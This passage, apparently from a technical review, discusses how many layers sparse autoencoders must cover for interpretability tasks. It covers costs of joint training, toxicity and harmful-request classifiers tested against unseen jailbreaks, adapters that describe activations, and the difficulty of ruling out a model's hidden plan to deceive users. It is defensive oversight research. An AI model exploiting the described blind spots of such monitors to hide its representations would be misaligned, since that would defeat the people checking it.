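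The method trains latents to be predictable from the latents one layer earlier. To test this, Kaneko's team multiplied each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder, which gives the strength of the link between each latent and every latent in the next layer. They measured how much of a latent's total link strength went to its five strongest links. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 54.5% for their method, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders, 34.4% for CLTs and 27.2% for separate TopK SAEs. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17.

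Training optimises something close to these link strengths, so tests of effects it does not optimise provide better evidence. When the team used latents to change the sentiment or truthfulness of the output, Sparse-to-Sparse had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every alternative in 12. The team set all methods to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, so stronger interventions do not explain the result.

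Training took about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs. But the second phase divides a fixed amount of text among the layers. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, each step from one layer to the next received only about 28 million tokens, and a deeper model would need more text to give each layer the same amount. Because every layer learns to predict the latents of the next, replacing the dictionary at layer 20 would also require retraining those at layers 1 to 19.

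### Where the burden of depth goes

Joint training changes which costs grow with depth. The table applies the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, to dictionaries of width 131,072. This is the width at each layer for the separate SAEs and the CLT, and the total width for the crosscoder.

| | Separate SAEs | Acausal crosscoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34 billion | 34 billion | 301 billion |
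| Latents to describe | 4.2 million | 131,072 | 4.2 million |
| Describing and scoring them | $54,000 | $1,700 | $54,000 |
| Smallest amount of memory for weights and optimiser during training | 17 GB | 550 GB | 4.8 TB |

The crosscoder greatly reduces the work of labelling and removes the need to match latents between layers, but it does not reduce the number of weights. It also has only 131,072 latents to represent everything that happens in 32 layers. If it needed four times as many, it would have 137 billion weights, though the descriptions would still cost only $6,700. Depth therefore makes crosscoders more expensive to train but cheaper to label. The CLT at this width has neither advantage, and the argument for using it is that it gives shorter circuits.

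The difference in memory matters most to small groups. They can train separate SAEs one after another on a single GPU and stop after the layers they need. A joint model has to hold the weights for all its layers at once, and a researcher who is dissatisfied with one layer can't replace that part on its own. An acausal crosscoder is also awkward for monitoring or steering a model as it runs, because its latent activations can't be computed until the last layer has finished.

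Joint training therefore removes much of the duplication in a per-layer suite, but one larger model now needs most of the compute and memory that the separate models would have used. Sparse kernels make the computation manageable, and factorised weights might reduce the memory needed. Neither has yet made it easy to train jointly on every layer of a large model. Gemma Scope 2 provides CLTs only for models with up to 1 billion parameters, while its separate SAEs cover every layer of a model with 27 billion.

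## Which questions require every layer

Tasks that involve understanding a model require very different numbers of layers. A developer who wants to detect toxic messages needs only one layer, if that layer separates toxic text from clean text well. Someone who claims that a model represents nothing harmful anywhere has to examine every layer. The table sorts common uses of SAEs by the layer coverage they need.

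| Use | Layers needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | Usually one, sometimes a few | The property only has to be readable somewhere |
| Steering the model's behaviour | Usually one | A change to the residual stream reaches all later layers |
| Finding unexpected patterns in a dataset | One | The question is about the text, not the model |
| Finding where the model computes a property | A range | The range must include a layer before the computation and one after it |
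| Tracing a computation from input to output | All | Any layer may contribute a step |
| Ruling out that the model represents something | All | The feature may exist at only a few layers |

### Choosing one layer

Many researchers choose a layer by convention. Shi and colleagues describe the standard choice as a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. They cite previous findings that early layers mostly assemble tokens into words and later ones specialise in predicting the next token.

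One convention for choosing a layer can't suit every property. In research notes published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that layer 20 was the most reliable for detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. That layer is only about halfway through the model's 42 layers.

*Qwen-Scope* includes a comparison of all layers on one task, classifying toxic text. The team took 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 per language to select latents and 1,000 to test them. For each latent $f$ at a given layer, they computed

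$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean}),$$

where a latent fires on a text if it is active on at least one token. They kept up to ten latents with the largest differences, and classified a text as toxic if any of them fired. The method trains no further weights.

In English, the classifier at the best layer had an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The F1 score combines the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Only a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers scored this well, and using more than a few latents added little. Latents selected on English texts also worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The best layers for this transfer were deeper in the larger model, so a good layer for one language and model may be a poor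 one for another.

The team also found a way to choose a layer without testing each one. They find the largest $\Delta_f$ at each layer and choose the layer where it is highest. If the best latent at layer 18 fires on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, layer 18 scores 0.80. The chosen layer was usually the best on the test texts or close to it. Selecting latents also takes little labelled data, since a tenth of the selection texts gave about 99% of the original performance.

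This method still needs an SAE at every layer, even though the finished classifier uses only one. A group without a suite of SAEs could instead train a linear probe at each layer, which takes very little compute, and then train a single SAE where the probe works best. The best layer for a probe may not be the best for an SAE, but the probes would at least rule out layers where the property is hard to read.

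### Combining several layers

To combine layers, the Qwen team then ranked them by their largest $\Delta_f$, took the best latent from each of the top few, and classified a text as toxic if any of these latents fired. Combining layers helped most in languages where no single layer gave a strong signal. The team reported the gain of the best combination for each language over the single-layer classifier, so the published gains are somewhat too high if the team chose the number of layers on the test texts.

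Strong layers gain less from adding a latent from another layer because the extra false alarms can outweigh the few extra toxic texts detected. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones. With equal numbers of both, its F1 score is 0.84. If we add an equally good latent from another layer, with independent errors, and flag a text when either fires, detection rises to 96% and false alarms to 19%, for an F1 score of 0.89. But if the first latent already detects 95% of toxic texts with 5% false alarms, adding the same second latent lowers the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.93.

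*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) compared one layer with all layers on a harder task, finding an intermediate conclusion that the model never writes down. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may first work out that the author is Plato. The team chose 500 such questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, and looked for the unstated name in the model's activations at all 32 layers and 20 token positions.

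They did not use SAEs for this. Instead, they trained an adapter, a small function that converts an activation vector $h$ into something the model can take as input in place of a word:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b.$$

$\alpha$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a learned vector. The language model stays unchanged. Given a prompt for the meaning of the inserted "word", it generates a short description. For comparison, a linear probe trained at each layer predicts a vector that identifies the name.

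| | Best single layer | All layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Linear probes | 67.0% | 85.6% |

Using all the layers recovered two-thirds of the names that the adapter missed at its best layer. Intermediate conclusions may appear at different depths for different questions, which would explain why no single layer is enough. But using all the layers also gives the adapter more chances to produce the name. The team generated ten descriptions for each layer and token, or 6,400 per question, and counted the name as found if any of them contained it. In questions where both the trained adapter and an untrained version succeeded, only 4.3% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the right person or thing. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick it out from thousands of descriptions.

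### Finding where the model computes a property

To find the layer that creates a feature, a researcher needs one layer where the feature is absent and a later one where it is present. If the feature stays in the residual stream once the model has written it, the researcher can find the first layer where it is present by repeatedly halving the range. In a 32-layer model, this takes at most five tests, starting with layer 16 and then layer 8 or 24, depending on the result.

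Halving the search range fails if the feature disappears at a later layer. If the model writes a feature at layer 10 and erases it at layer 14, a test at layer 16 finds nothing, and the search continues among layers 17 to 32, where the feature never appears. Testing every layer avoids this mistake.

The tests also require identifying the same feature at each layer. With separate SAEs, this means matching latents across layers, which introduces errors. Training a separate probe at each layer avoids the matching, but a probe can succeed too early. A probe for "this sentence is about France" might work at layer 1 because the sentence contains the word "Paris", long before the model has combined the words into a representation of the topic. The SAEs and probes give a range of candidate layers, and changing each candidate's output can then show which one matters.

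### A feature that disappears before layer 20

Suppose a chatbot infers that a user is a child. The MLP at layer 10 writes this feature into the residual stream as $3c$, where $c$ is a unit vector, and the MLP at layer 14 erases it by writing $-3c$. The feature is present only after layers 10 through 13. An SAE at layer 20 can't read it directly, however good its dictionary is, because its input no longer contains $3c$.

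The SAE at layer 20 could still reveal an effect of the feature, but it wouldn't show that the feature was the cause. Suppose the MLP at layer 12 reads $3c$ and writes a direction for "use simple words", which lasts until the final layer. A latent at layer 20 can detect that direction, but the chatbot also uses simple words for other reasons, such as a request for a short summary. Suppose the latent is active in 10% of conversations. If the chatbot infers that the user is a child in 2% of conversations, and always uses simple words when it does, then it inferred a child in only 20% of the conversations where the latent is active.

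The feature could leave a trace in two other ways. An attention head at layer 13 might copy the information to a later token in a different direction, which layer 14 does not change. Or layer 14 might write only $-2.7c$, leaving $0.3c$. That remainder has 1% of the feature's original squared length, so an SAE at layer 20 would be unlikely to learn a latent for it. A linear probe trained on labelled conversations might still detect it if activations vary little along $c$ for other reasons.

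How much an erased feature matters depends on the question. The feature can affect the chatbot's reply only if it affects something that lasts. A developer who only wants to know what the chatbot is about to do can therefore concentrate on later layers, but one who wants to know whether the chatbot treats users differently because it thinks they are children has to look at layers 10 to 13.

An SAE at every fourth layer is enough to include a layer where this feature is present. More generally, SAEs at every $m$th layer can catch any feature that lasts for at least $m$ layers, if the dictionary at a layer where it is present has a suitable latent. SAEs at only the four main depths of Gemma Scope 2 would miss a feature present only from layer 17 to layer 30 of its largest model.

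The earlier results from matched latents and multi-layer SAEs are too mixed to show what spacing would be safe.

### Tracing a computation and ruling one out

Researchers can build a rough circuit from SAEs at a few layers. With SAEs at layers 10 and 20, they can remove a latent at layer 10 and measure which latents change at layer 20. This shows which latents the removed one influences, but not what happens in the nine layers between. To identify each step, they need an SAE at every layer where a step might occur, and they usually don't know in advance which layers those are. Pruning a finished circuit may leave latents at only a few layers, but researchers need the full set of SAEs first to find out that the pruned latents matter less.

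Ruling something out is harder still. A claim that a model represents no plan to deceive its users requires looking at every layer, but finding no such latent would not prove the claim. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real language models may give better or worse results, but the figure shows how far apart covering every layer and covering every feature can be. Suppose each SAE had a 9% chance of containing the child feature, independently at each of the four layers where it exists. The chance that at least one of them contained it would be

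$$1 - 0.91^4 \approx 31\%.$$

Dictionaries at neighbouring layers probably tend to miss the same features, which would make the true chance lower.

Sam Marks, who has worked on circuits of SAE latents, wrote that many people had been excited about SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that he says depends on interpretability being exhaustive and highly accurate. He thinks they have good reason to be disappointed. But he doubts that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough kind, and he expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the rough kind should already be useful. If he is right, a few well-chosen layers would provide much of the value, and interpreting every layer would be necessary mainly for enumerative safety, which current SAEs can't achieve anyway.

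### DeepMind's change of priority

Smith's team tested whether SAEs could help with a task that matters outside interpretability research. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

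An ordinary linear probe generalised better than classifiers based on a few SAE latents. The team had expected the reverse, because the probe can use every coordinate and so might pick up on accidental patterns. The probe scored over 0.999 on new kinds of prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Classifiers with several latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but were clearly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

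In a further test, a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise, which helps explain the failure.

Smith and colleagues write that these results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports several tasks where SAEs first looked promising, but simple methods without SAEs then did about as well. SAE latents also often fail to fire on examples they should detect, and their weak activations can be hard to interpret. Most of the successes seemed to Smith's team to involve narrow or artificial tasks. The team decided to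 make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

They did not conclude that SAEs were useless. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in the dataset were in the harmless half, so a classifier could have done well by detecting questions. They corrected the dataset before training, which also helped the linear probe.

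Marks objects that these experiments don't test whether SAEs find a complete set of clear concepts. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than dense probes, because that requires a separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thinks the results show more about the limits of interpretability on this task than about SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that they had become less sure that even an optimal SAE should outperform dense probes. But Marks's objection doesn't explain all of the results, because the loss of information in the reconstructions is a defect of the SAEs themselves.

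The experiments used one layer, so they provide little evidence about tasks that need many, which helps explain why DeepMind released a larger suite in December 2025. The Gemma Scope 2 paper was written by McDougall and five colleagues, all of whom had also co-written the March notes. They say they released the suite because of a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models behave and to analyse the circuits behind complex, multi-step behaviour. They are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but say they are less excited about new SAE designs. This is largely consistent with the March notes, which gave lower priority to improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. The size of the suite is less consistent with the notes, where the team suggested that lower-quality SAEs might be worth accepting for a smaller up-front cost.

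### Development tools and circuits

The Qwen team argues that researchers should use SAE latents to build and improve models, not only to describe them afterwards. In one example, Qwen3 unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English only.

In another application, they compared tests of model ability by the latents that their questions activate. Of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, 63% were also active on the harder MATH set, while 10% of those active on MATH were active on GSM8K. This suggests that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K. Across 17 tests, redundancy estimated from latents, without any model scores, had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy estimated from the scores of 26 models.

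They also looked for safety-related latents that the existing training examples did not activate, and generated new examples that activated them. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 of these synthetic ones gave results close to those from 120,000 safety examples.

These applications are useful, but the comparison of tests uses an SAE at one chosen layer, and the synthetic examples all come from latents at layer 30. A full suite lets each application use a different layer, but this is a much weaker reason to cover every layer than the needs of circuit analysis. The toxicity experiments also don't include a linear probe trained on the same texts, which would be a useful comparison given DeepMind's results.

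The case for circuit tracing depends on covering every layer. McDougall and colleagues hope dictionaries for all layers will help explain jailbreaks and cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. A single layer can show that the model represents a request as harmful, but not how a jailbreak stops that representation from leading to a refusal.

Another participant in the exchange with Marks likes the work on cross-layer transcoders as a way to generate hypotheses. He finds it unclear whether SAEs do this better than other methods, especially those without a large up-front cost. Interest in SAEs has continued since then, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include early work on a new type of SAE.

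### Cheaper ways to read every layer

Covering every layer takes a lot of compute because of the SAEs, not because of the number of layers. If the training prompts in DeepMind's experiment averaged 200 tokens, running them through Gemma 2 9B once would take about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. That pass produces activations at every layer, and training 42 linear probes on them adds very little compute. By the earlier estimate, the least compute-intensive full set of residual stream SAEs for the same model takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, 8,000 times as much.

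A probe detects only the property that its labelled examples define. A developer who never thought to test whether a chatbot infers users' ages would have no probe for this, but an SAE might still have a latent that reveals the inference.

Pepper's adapters are a compromise, because they can produce descriptions that nobody specified in advance. Training an adapter for a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters took four to six hours on one A100 GPU. Pepper and colleagues estimate that all their training runs took 50 to 80 GPU-hours in total. They report about 10 GPU-hours for an adapter at the 70-billion scale, but their table lists 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, which is 27 to 45 GPU-hours.

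The table compares the three methods for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs have 131,072 latents per layer, and the adapter estimate assumes a 20-token description.

| | Linear probes at 32 layers | One adapter | SAEs at 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 131,000 per property | 4,097 | 34 billion |
| Training | One pass over labelled examples | 4–6 GPU-hours | About 4,000 GPU-hours |
| Training data | Examples with and without the property | Vectors with descriptions | Unlabelled text |
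| FLOPs to read one activation | 8,192 | At least 3 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| Can find unexpected properties | No | Yes | Yes |

An adapter takes little computation to train but a lot to run, because the language model has to write a description of every activation. Reading one activation takes about 300 times as much computation as running an SAE's encoder. Adapters are therefore better for studying a few important prompts at every layer than for monitoring every conversation.

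The adapters also depend less on the layer than SAEs do. In the test with unspoken names, one adapter read all 32 layers, while each layer needed its own probe. In another experiment, Pepper's team trained a single adapter on vectors from the middle half of a model's layers, without specifying which layer each vector came from, and it could describe vectors from any of those layers. An adapter's task is easier than an SAE's in one respect, because it only has to produce the right words, not reconstruct the activation.

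An adapter's descriptions can be fluent and wrong. About 85% of the improvement over an untrained method came from the vector $b$, which is the same for every activation. On its own, $b$ makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the training data, so a description can be plausible even when the activation contributes little to it. Pepper's team checked descriptions of SAE latents by having the model write new texts that fit each description and measuring how often the latent fired on them. For latents from an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's descriptions succeeded 70% of the time, versus 60% for the original labels and paraphrases of them.

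Adapters don't fully replace SAEs, because that check needs an SAE and some of the adapters were trained on SAE latents and their labels. But the adapters that worked best on the unspoken names were trained on activations for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, with descriptions that cost around $300 to generate. A group that wants to examine every layer of a model could start with one of these adapters and train SAEs only at the layers where its output suggests something worth studying.
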